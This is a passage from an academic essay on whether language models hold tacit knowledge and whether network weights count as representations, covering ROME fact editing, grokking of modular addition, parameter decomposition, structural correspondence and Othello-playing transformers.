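In the small example, suppose the edit is meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, whose value is (6, 2). The correction is (6, 2) − (4, 1) = (2, 1). Since the two keys do not overlap, C drops out of the calculation, and the rows of W become (6, 2) and (2, 5). The Eiffel Tower now gives (6, 2), and the Brandenburg Gate still gives (2, 5).

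Keys in a real network overlap. If another sentence about the Eiffel Tower produces the key (0.9, 0.1), its value moves from (3.8, 1.4) to (5.6, 2.3), which is nine tenths of the correction. Another landmark with the key (0.3, 0.7) receives three tenths of the correction, though its value should have stayed the same. The share of the correction a key receives thus depends on the nearness Budding describes, and it falls off gradually, with no cutoff.

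Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they compiled. For each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. They also checked whether the old answer remained more probable for neighbouring subjects, meaning similar subjects for which it is true. For example, after an edit that places Paris outside France, the model should still place Marseille in France. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning, which here means ordinary training of one layer on the new statement.

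| Model and test (% of cases) | Before editing | After ROME | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL: new answer, original wording | 22.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 XL: new answer, paraphrases | 24.7 | 96.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-2 XL: old answer, neighbouring subjects | 78.1 | 75.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J: new answer, original wording | 16.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J: new answer, paraphrases | 18.6 | 99.1 | 96.6 |
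| GPT-J: old answer, neighbouring subjects | 83.0 | 78.9 | 10.3 |

Budding thinks these results are roughly what causal systematicity predicts. If one mechanism handles all the sentences about a fact and no others, changing it should change the answers for all those sentences and leave other answers unchanged. She notes that in a fully systematic network both the paraphrase score and the score for neighbouring subjects would be 100%. That standard is too strict for the neighbours, because GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong answer for more than a fifth of them before any editing. ROME lowered the neighbour score by only 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

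The paraphrase scores somewhat overstate how well the edits carry over, because they count a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even slightly. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording, but by only 62.7 in paraphrases. For GPT-J, the figures were 99.4 and 74.1. The edits carry over to paraphrases, but less strongly, as one would expect if the paraphrases' keys only partly overlap with the averaged key.

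Meng and colleagues also used an older test with randomly chosen unrelated facts. Accuracy on these was 24.2% both before and after editing with ROME. They put little weight on this result because editing is much more likely to damage facts about similar subjects than facts about random ones.

The paraphrases are also a limited test of syntactic structure because they always keep the subject's exact name, even though they reword the question and put unrelated text in front of it. They test Davies's own example quite well, since the edit still takes effect when the same name appears in different contexts. But they do not test whether the edit affects a sentence that describes the subject without naming it, such as one about "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built". Budding's claim that nearness in meaning can replace a shared property covers such cases too, so these results do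 not fully support it.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

The case for a causal common factor would be stronger if edits worked best in the layers where a model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, it measured the effect of tracing at several layers and the success of a ROME edit at the same layers.

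The tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success. In GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

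ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in these tests, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is the same condition that tracing uses.

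Meng and colleagues had found that edits work best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which agrees with the tracing results. Both results can be true because Meng and colleagues compared averages. Facts may generally pass through the middle layers, and edits may generally work well there, even if the location of a particular fact doesn't predict where an edit to it will succeed.

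Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the network gathers in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, citing evidence that swapping a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues find their own suggestion surprising because they believe that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, and they leave the matter to later research.

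The possibility of overriding weakens Budding's argument more than she allows. Changing the word speaker's state for "a" reveals what that existing state was doing, whereas ROME adds a new association, calculated to produce the desired answer. When the model gives the new answer to many wordings of the question, this shows that the processing of all of them passes through a point where one addition can redirect it. The old answer might still have come from several layers, or from separate copies that served different wordings.

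Budding acknowledges that a causal common factor might extend over several layers, and that networks are often redundant. A factor spread over several layers could still meet Davies's conditions, since a mechanism can have parts in many places, provided that all the wordings use it. Separate copies for separate wordings would be a problem on a strict reading, as they were for the speaker with two states for "a". The experiments with ROME do not show whether the wordings share one mechanism or use separate copies.

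### Facts that follow from an edited fact

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also conclude that it is in Italy. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a language model also changed the facts it implies, and found that it often did not. Meng and colleagues had already noticed a simple case of this, in which a statement and its reversed form each required a separate edit.

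Edits can also change more than they should. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither claim follows from his being a doctor. The edit seems to have led the model to associate Curie with famous medical figures in general, while it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan, a neighbouring subject, the same field as before. The scores for neighbouring subjects would not reveal this kind of change, because they test the same property in other people, not other properties of the same person.

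An edited model may fail to update a fact's implications for at least two reasons. It might store "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" separately, so that changing one leaves the other intact. Or it might normally derive the country from the city, but through computations that an edit at one token and in one layer does not affect. Only in the first case does the failure reflect how the model held the fact before the edit.

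Neither explanation would refute Davies's account, since a system is causally systematic only relative to a pattern. All the wordings of "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" might share a mechanism that sentences about France do not use. The model would then be a word speaker with respect to wordings but a list speaker with respect to facts. It would have one entry for each fact, and many sentences would lead to that entry. This is more than a table of memorized sentences, but much less than people usually mean by knowing where Paris is.

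### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have used ROME as an established tool, and two of them give further reasons not to treat inserted facts as examples of learned ones. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examines the mark that an edit leaves in the weights. A ROME edit is a rank-one change, which means that every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers. In the small example, the rows are (2, 0) and (1, 0), both multiples of (1, 0). According to the paper, this regularity may make it possible to identify the edited layer, and the edited weights can be used to identify which relation the edit changed. If investigators can recognize an inserted fact from the weights alone, the model does not hold it in quite the same way as the facts it learned in training.

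*CounterMoral* (2026) applies several editing methods to moral judgements. It uses ROME at a preset layer, without causal tracing. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, this is a reasonable shortcut for changing a model's outputs, but such an edit does not show where in the model the original judgement was stored.

Its main experiments use GPT-2 XL (2019), with a smaller trial on Llama-2-7b (2023). Budding thinks it reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in more recent models because they perform better. But better performance is evidence from behaviour, and Hase and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models larger than GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. These experiments don't show how the far larger models of 2026 store facts.

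### Which conditions the models meet

Language models meet the condition of semantic description easily, since their inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention.

The case for syntactic structure is good when the inputs repeat the subject's name. The name's tokens start with the same embeddings in every sentence, and the edits show that the middle-layer patterns built from them are similar enough to engage the same altered weights. Davies's objection from "coffee" therefore does not rule out tacit knowledge in transformers. For inputs that describe the subject without naming it, Budding's weaker condition remains a plausible hypothesis.

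Causal systematicity is the hardest condition to establish. There is strong evidence that when researchers insert a fact into GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, one change to the weights affects many wordings of that fact, though some more than others, and leaves neighbouring subjects largely unaffected. The evidence is only suggestive for facts that the models learned in training. Tracing shows that the middle feedforward layers help to recall these facts, but not that one mechanism handles every wording of a given fact.

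Both conclusions cover only simple facts that link a named subject to a single property, such as a landmark's city or a scientist's field. Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Testing whether the conclusions hold for a rule such as subtraction, which applies even to numbers nobody has listed, would require separate experiments.

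## Whether weights are themselves representations

On Davies's account, only a system's inputs and outputs have to represent something, so a network could tacitly know a rule even if its weights represented nothing. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether the weights are themselves representations.

### Knowledge in the connections

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, held that a network's knowledge lies in its connections. On their account, a network stores weights that recreate a pattern of activation when a suitable input arrives, rather than storing the pattern itself and retrieving it later. The same weights can do this for many patterns, which is known as superposed storage.

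One of their examples is a network that produces the smell of a rose or a steak from the sight of it. In a smaller version, the sight of a rose is (1, 1) and its smell is (2, 4), while the sight of a steak is (1, −1) and its smell is (4, 2). A table of weights with the rows (3, −1) and (3, 1) produces both smells. For the rose, the rows give 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. For the steak, they give 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. All four weights contribute to both smells.

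On a rival view, only activations represent anything, and the weights just dispose the network to produce them. The activation pattern (2, 4), for example, represents the smell of a rose while it lasts. The rest of the time, the network has only a tendency to produce that pattern, as a glass on a shelf has a tendency to break.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, recommends distinguishing the contents stored in a network's weights from those of its activations, and allows that a network may have several kinds of vehicle. But someone who thinks weights are vehicles still has to show that they function as representations.

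### Ramsey's argument

William Ramsey, who had argued with Stich and Garon that superposed storage leaves no room for separate beliefs, came to think that such weights do not represent anything. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, examines the idea that a system tacitly represents whatever knowledge its dispositions reflect. His case against applying this idea to weights runs roughly as follows:

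1. An item represents something only if it works as a stand-in for that thing, so that its content helps to explain what the system does.
2. A trained network stores everything it has learned together, in the same weights.
3. No part of the weights therefore stands in for any particular thing.
4. All that remains is that the weights as a whole dispose the network to give the right outputs.
5. A disposition explains those outputs just as well if nobody credits it with a content.
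6. There is therefore no reason to call the weights representations.

Ramsey calls the demand in the first step the job description challenge. According to Sprevak's (2011) *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, a representation must have content that does not depend on someone else's interpretation, it must interact causally with other states, and its content must be relevant to its causal role. A firing pin shows why Ramsey requires the last condition. It reliably links a gun's trigger to the shot, and the gunsmith put it there for that purpose, but saying that it represents the trigger explains nothing more.

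For the second step, Ramsey had compared networks with classical programs in a 1997 paper. Classical programs usually encode the commands for separate stages of a computation in separate structures, but in a network, he wrote, "all the system's know-how is superimposed on all the weights".

The fifth step relies on dispositions being common. According to Grush's (2008) summary in *Representation Reconsidered*, representations would be almost everywhere if every disposition counted as one, and psychologists lose nothing by speaking of dispositions instead. Ramsey makes a related complaint in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book. If any mechanism that produces an ability represents the know-how behind it, nobody could conceive of a purely mechanical explanation of the mind. Yet evidence should be able to refute the claim that minds use representations.

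The third step is the weakest. In the example of the rose and the steak, the table of weights is the sum of one table with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) and another with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). The first turns the sight of a rose into its smell and the sight of a steak into (0, 0), while the second turns the sight of a steak into its smell and the sight of a rose into (0, 0). So the weights have a part that serves only the rose, although it is spread over all four numbers. Things stored in the same weights can still have separate parts, and finding out whether they do in a given network takes further work.

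Ramsey could accept this and still rely on the fifth step, since a separate part might be only a separate disposition. Grush objects instead that Ramsey ties each kind of representation too closely to one kind of system. Questions about tacit representation also arise for classical programs, and Grush thinks a brain probably performs some tasks with representations and others without. Likewise, some of a network's weights could represent something while others do not.

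### The chess program and its queen

Dennett described a classical chess program that tended to bring its queen out early, though nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The designer of a rival program said of it, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board.

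In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways this could happen. For example, the program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move is good enough. If it prefers aggressive moves, which are rare early in a game, it will often reach the queen too soon. The assumption that only a queen move will do is then built into the order of its steps.

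Alternatively, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. The tendency then depends partly on how the opponents play. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that list only turns and landmarks, with no address. Someone who follows them in another town will end up somewhere else.

The program might also contain the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the program would then believe it should deploy the queen early. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it records them and uses the record to choose a move. An executed rule still puts information into the system, and Cummins thinks that psychological explanations depend on such information.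 But the program cannot use the rule as a premise or check it against evidence.

By this standard, most weights are like executed instructions, because a network multiplies by its weights and does not look anything up in them. The computer that runs the network does read them from a file, but according to Cummins, a chess program's file is data for the system that runs the program, not for the program itself.

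If Cummins is right, weights can hold information about a domain without representing it. The weights could still contain a theory in Stich and Nichols's wide sense, but we would have to read loosely Stich and Nichols's 1995 description of folk psychology as an "internally represented" body of information.

The distinction between executing and representing comes from machines that keep instructions and data apart. Frances Egan points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionist networks lack this separation. A weight both stores the result of training and does the processing, so knowing that a network executes its weights does not settle whether they also represent something.

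Another way to draw the boundary is by how much work it takes to get the information. The last digit of 391 shows that it is odd, and this check takes no longer for a longer number. The digits also determine its factors, 17 and 23, but finding factors takes more steps as numbers get longer. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argues that ordinary intuitions about explicitness conflict, and proposes a criterion based on whether a system can obtain the information in constant time.

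*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) contrasts two ways of judging whether information is explicit: counting the steps needed to retrieve it and looking for a suitable structure. It defends a position between them, on which explicitness is a matter of degree. Some middle position seems necessary for networks, because a network takes the same number of steps for every input, one pass through its layers. If only the number of steps mattered, everything the network could answer in one pass would be explicit, however the weights stored it.

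### Weights shaped like colours

O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do connectionist networks compute?*, accept Ramsey's demand and try to show that weights meet it. They argue that activations alone cannot account for a network's success, because activations are the products of processing. The weights determine which activation pattern an input produces, so the weights must have content if content is to shape the processing.

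O'Brien and Opie's evidence comes from small networks that sort light into colours, based on a design by Laakso and Cottrell. Each input has 61 numbers, recording how much light a surface reflects at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. These feed three middle units. O'Brien and Opie trained twenty networks from different starting weights and compared the weights of every pair. The correlations were scattered around zero, so the networks seemed to have nothing in common at the level of weights, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have predicted.

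O'Brien and Opie then trained networks on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue, and plotted the 61 weights leading into each middle unit as a curve. In a typical network, each of the three curves looked like the average spectrum of a different colour. The similarity explains how the network works, because a unit's weighted sum tends to be large when its curve has the same shape as the input's. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the weights are structural representations, because they represent the colours by resembling them.

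This result counts against the second step of Ramsey's argument, because separate groups of weights in these networks do separate jobs. But the networks had three middle units and only three colours to learn, so little had to be stored together. The result is also less effective against his demand for a stand-in, because weights could do separate jobs without standing in for anything. Similarly, the fit between a lock and its key can explain why the lock opens without our saying that the lock represents the key.

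Sprevak thinks Ramsey looks too narrowly for internal parts that stand in for things in the world. On Sprevak's view, a part can count as a representation because of its role in a wider explanation of how a system succeeds in dealing with the world, and connectionist models offer such explanations as often as classical ones do. Whether a particular network's weights represent anything would then depend on whether the best explanation of the network's success has to mention what they stand for.

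### Addition on a circle

A network that learned to add allows a more detailed test, because researchers have worked out how it gets its answers. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, just as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a one-block transformer to add with modulus 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and no rule of addition, and it eventually learned to add the remaining pairs.

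The network treats each number as a position on a circle. If the modulus is P, the number a lies at the angle wa, where w is 360°/P multiplied by a whole number called the frequency. The embedding weights hold the coordinates of this position, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network does by using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

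sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention and feedforward layers together approximate these products. The output weights then give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

If P is prime, this score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.

With modulus 5, for example, 3 + 4 should give 2. At frequency 1 the numbers lie 72° apart, so 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81. The second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) lies at 144°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores at this frequency and at frequency 2, where the numbers lie 144° apart.

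| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Two wrong answers still score 0.31 at either frequency alone. Adding the scores makes the right answer stand out, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Adding the scores matters more with a larger modulus. When the modulus is 113, the best wrong answers score 0.998 at a single frequency.

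The trained network relied on five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found them partly by reading the weights leading from the feedforward units to the output, which were close to a sum of sines and cosines at just these frequencies. In ablations, removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

The network took time to learn this method. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but kept failing on new ones until much later, when it suddenly improved, a pattern called grokking. To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues measured its errors with only the key frequencies kept, and again with only those removed. Both measures changed gradually, well before the sudden improvement.

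*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports one explanation for this delay, which is that memorized answers compete with a general method. Because training penalizes large weights, it favours whichever solution uses weights more efficiently. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), interference from the memorized answers holds back the general method until training removes them. For part of training, then, the same weights held both something like a table of answers and something like a rule for working them out.

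*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorization to principled understanding. In Davies's terms, the finished network is a good candidate for tacit knowledge of a rule, because it uses the weights that hold the position of 3 in every sum that includes 3, and the same later weights combine every pair. The five frequencies work together on every sum instead of each handling only some of them, so they don't raise the same problem as the speaker with two states for "a".

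The embedding weights can also reasonably be called representations. When the number 3 appears in an input, the network looks up the row of weights for 3 and computes with it, so the row works more like an entry in a printed table of sines than like an instruction. Someone could predict every output from the network's multiplications and additions alone, but explaining why the outputs are correct, even for pairs that were not in the training set, requires saying that the rows give positions on a circle and that adding angles amounts to modular addition.

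Ramsey's own views partly support this. Grush reports that Ramsey does count the symbols that one part of a classical program passes to another as representations. For example, we can understand a part of the program as multiplying only if we take its inputs and outputs to stand for numbers. The same reasoning applies to the activations that carry cos(w(a + b)) to the output weights, and to the rows that the embedding layer passes on. It applies less well to the weights that do the combining, which are closer to Cummins's executed rules.

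His condition that a representation have its own content is harder to meet. The network would have learned the same weights if the 113 inputs had stood for seats at a round table and the outputs for the seat someone reaches after moving a certain number of places. The explanation requires the weights to stand for positions in a cycle, but nothing in the network determines that the positions are numbers.

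### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers cannot always tell which method a network uses from its embedding weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues give the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues found, and show that very similar networks often use another method, which they call the "Pizza".

A network that uses the Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. With modulus 5, the point halfway between 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), and the point halfway between 0 and 2 is (0.10, 0.29). Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 5, and both points lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, like the cuts through a pizza, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the point is on.

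Unlike the Clock, the Pizza method gives a weaker signal the closer the halfway point is to the centre. That point is only 0.31 from the centre for 0 and 2, compared with 0.81 for 3 and 4. The network therefore needs other frequencies to make up for the weak signals. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side, and that networks switch sharply from one method to the other as their width and the strength of their attention vary.

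The row for 3 has the same content in both networks, since it gives the position of 3 on a circle. Peacocke would group the networks at level 1.5, because they draw on the same information, and separate them at level 2, because they use different algorithms. A researcher can therefore be right about what the weights represent but wrong about the algorithm. Someone who saw the circle in the embedding weights and assumed that the network used the trigonometric identities would often be mistaken.

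The two methods may also be more similar than their names suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition share a single algorithm when described abstractly enough.

### Splitting weights into components

Researchers understood the addition network because they could guess which mathematics to look for. Nobody has such a guess for most of what a language model has learned. Parameter decomposition is meant to find the parts of a network's weights without a guess, by splitting the weights into components as one can split the table for the rose and the steak.

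*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements for splitting a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few as possible for any given input, and each must be as simple as possible. The separate tables for the rose and the steak meet all three. They add up to the original table, each sight needs only one, and each is rank-one, like the change a ROME edit makes. Splitting the original table into its first and second rows would also give parts that add up to the whole, but every sight would need both.

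*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it estimates how much every component matters, keeps the few that matter most and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves. The stochastic method builds its components from rank-one pieces and learns to predict which pieces are needed for each input. It then scales down the others by random amounts, and training penalizes any resulting change in the output.

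So far these methods have worked best on very small networks. The attribution-based method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. In one that passes five inputs through two middle units, it found a component for each input. The method relies on an assumption about how a network responds to changes in its weights, which held approximately for those networks but may not hold for larger ones. The stochastic method handles slightly larger and more complex networks and needs less careful tuning.

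*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the stochastic method to transformers. In a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences, it recovered the expected two-step mechanism. In GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, it located pieces that correspond to topics such as golf and basketball. Finding a few recognizable pieces falls far short of separating everything the model has learned, and GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards.

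A set of components can also reproduce a network's outputs without matching its mechanisms, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test. A decomposition passes only if, for any input, the important components reproduce the network's output no matter which of the other components are added back.

A component that passes this test undermines the third step of Ramsey's argument, since it is a part of the weights with its own function. It may also be the kind of causal common factor that Davies requires. But it need not be a stand-in for anything. The golf component, for example, might only make words about golf more likely whenever the input mentions golf, which would make it a relay like the firing pin. The case that it represents golf would be stronger if the model used it to answer many different questions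 about the game, and if altering it produced errors that made sense only as mistakes about golf.

Some of a network's knowledge may not correspond to any component. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* doubts that a complete catalogue of the features in a model's activations would fully describe the model, and the same doubt applies to a catalogue of components. Dennett's chess program tends to bring its queen out early. If that tendency comes from the order in which the program considers its pieces, a researcher could list every part of the program and find none dedicated to it.

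## When inner structure represents a domain

The weights of the addition network place the numbers around a circle, so relations between the rows of weights match relations between the numbers. According to one popular family of theories, such a match is at least part of what makes something a representation. The spatial relations between marks on a city map likewise match those between the streets, so a reader can use the map to plan a walk.

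### Matching relations

Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. Let f be a mapping that assigns a vehicle inside a system to each item in a domain. Let R be a relation between the items, and S a relation between the vehicles. Then f is a structural correspondence if, for every a and b in the domain,

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes structural correspondence as an abstract kind of resemblance, in which only the pattern of relations has to match. Differences between activations can therefore correspond to distances between places, even though these are quite different kinds of relation.

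Suppose a network assigns 0.9 to Oslo, 0.4 to Rome and 0.1 to Cairo. The mapping from cities to numbers is a structural correspondence because one of these cities is farther north than another exactly when its number is greater.

Such a correspondence is much easier to achieve than it looks. There are six ways to pair three numbers with three cities, and if the numbers are all different, one of the six always puts the cities in the right order. Any three different numbers in the network therefore correspond to the cities under some mapping. They also correspond to Mercury, Venus and Earth in order of distance from the Sun, and to any other three things that have an order.

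Fixing the pairing in advance doesn't help. Suppose the network assigns 0.4 to Oslo, 0.1 to Rome and 0.9 to Cairo. "Is greater than" no longer matches "is farther north than", because it would put Cairo farthest north. But in mathematics a relation is a set of ordered pairs, and the set containing (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) does match. There are 512 possible relations on three items, and one of them will match whichever three different numbers the network assigns.

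Williams traces this worry back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing, because any collection with enough members has some relation with the required structure. For the same reason, if correspondence were enough for representation, a large network would represent practically everything.

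### Use and error

The set of pairs that makes the second assignment work can be written down, but nothing in the network responds to it. Defenders of structural representation therefore require the system to use the correspondence. Ramsey denies that ordinary weights represent anything, but he accepts that an inner map can meet his requirement that a representation act as a stand-in, because the system uses the map in place of the terrain. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski add that the match must help cause the system's success, so that a less accurate map would make the system do worse.

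Williams applies Nicholas Shea's 2018 version to language models by dividing it into two conditions. Causal sensitivity requires the system's processing to respond to the relation between the vehicles. Slight differences in colour between neurons may match something in the outside world, but they fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. Success relevance requires the match to help explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

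The network with the three cities illustrates both conditions. Suppose its later weights subtract Rome's number from Oslo's, and the network answers "north" if the result is positive. Its processing is then sensitive to which number is greater, which rules out the arbitrary set of pairs. If someone swaps 0.9 and 0.1, the network gets all three comparisons wrong, so its success depends on the match with the cities, and the match with the planets explains none of its answers.

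A theory of representation also has to allow for error. If a vehicle represented whatever it matched, a map with a misplaced bridge would be an accurate map of some other possible city. In a 1996 book, Cummins avoided this problem by distinguishing what a representation matches from its target, the thing the system applies it to. Heal's spare heart, for example, has other people's hearts as its target, but it may not match them.

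On Shea's account, as Williams presents it, the target depends on the history of the behaviour. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past, and this habit has lasted because many of them were flies. Catching a pellet therefore counts as a failure, even though the pellet is small, black and moving. By the same reasoning, if training rewarded a network for correct answers about cities, 0.95 for Cairo is a mistake about Cairo rather than a correct description of somewhere farther north.

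Pesonen instead argues, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, that a model represents its target if it is adequate for its user's purpose, whether or not its structure matches the target's. Scientists do learn a lot from models that heavily distort their subject. But calling a trained network adequate describes its success without explaining it. The structural account at least offers an explanation that researchers can test by changing how closely the structures match and seeing whether the network does worse.

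### The world or the text about it

A language model trained only on text raises another difficulty, because text has its own structure, which partly matches the world's. Williams recounts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, then replies in place of one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argue that it could answer a message about coconuts without being able to connect the word with coconuts.

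Structural correspondence seems to let a model represent things it has never been in contact with, since its activations can still match them. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard system of coordinates for colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Williams warns that people may use words for similar colours in similar contexts. The activations might then match the colours only because both match the way people write.

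Changing a model's activations can show what its processing is causally sensitive to. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular list of numbers to a country's activations. The researchers took the list from a question about Poland and added it to the activations for China, which moved the output towards "Beijing". The same list worked for many other countries, but it had no effect in 37% of cases. As Williams says, the experiment suggests that processing responds to a relation between activations. It does not show whether that relation concerns countries and their capitals or the words for them.

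The two possibilities imply different standards of success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it at first, "Warsaw" would be a false answer about Poland but still a good prediction of what people write. Williams uses Shea's appeal to history to choose between the standards. Pretraining, the first stage of training, corrects a model's weights only according to which words come next, so success at this stage means predicting probable text. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate their answers for honesty and helpfulness. An answer can earn a higher rating because it is true, so the facts also help to shape the weights.

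This argument is most convincing for facts that the raters check. Raters who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw" too, so their feedback would reinforce a common belief. But a model could also represent the world after pretraining alone. For example, to continue a text by someone bad at geography, it might work out the real capital and then adjust the answer.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's inner structure represents the world or text about it. The structure of the text differs in places from the structure of the facts. For example, writers may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, even though Canberra is the capital. Researchers could strengthen or weaken the model's match with each structure separately and see which change affects its performance more.

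Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this by shifting a model's activations towards or away from the true coordinates of the place in its input. Shifting them away made the model much worse at naming the right country, and shifting them closer helped slightly. They did not compare these effects with those of changing how well the activations matched word use. Both models had only been pretrained, so by Williams's standard they should have scored the answers by their probability as text rather than their truth.

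### A board recovered from lists of moves

Board games avoid part of this difficulty, because the moves so far completely determine the position on the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out the position from a list of moves means applying these rules to each move in turn.

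In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every initially empty square. The network received no information about the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. On new games, the move it gave the highest probability was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They also trained a network on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it could not have relied on memorized games.

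They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong about more than 20% of squares in every layer. A probe with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares when applied to a network with random weights, so most of the information came from training.

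In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. If an activation is +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc that nobody flips gives +1, −1, +1, −1 as the turns alternate, so no fixed weighting can identify black. The linear probes they trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas linear probes for black, white and empty got no higher than 75%.

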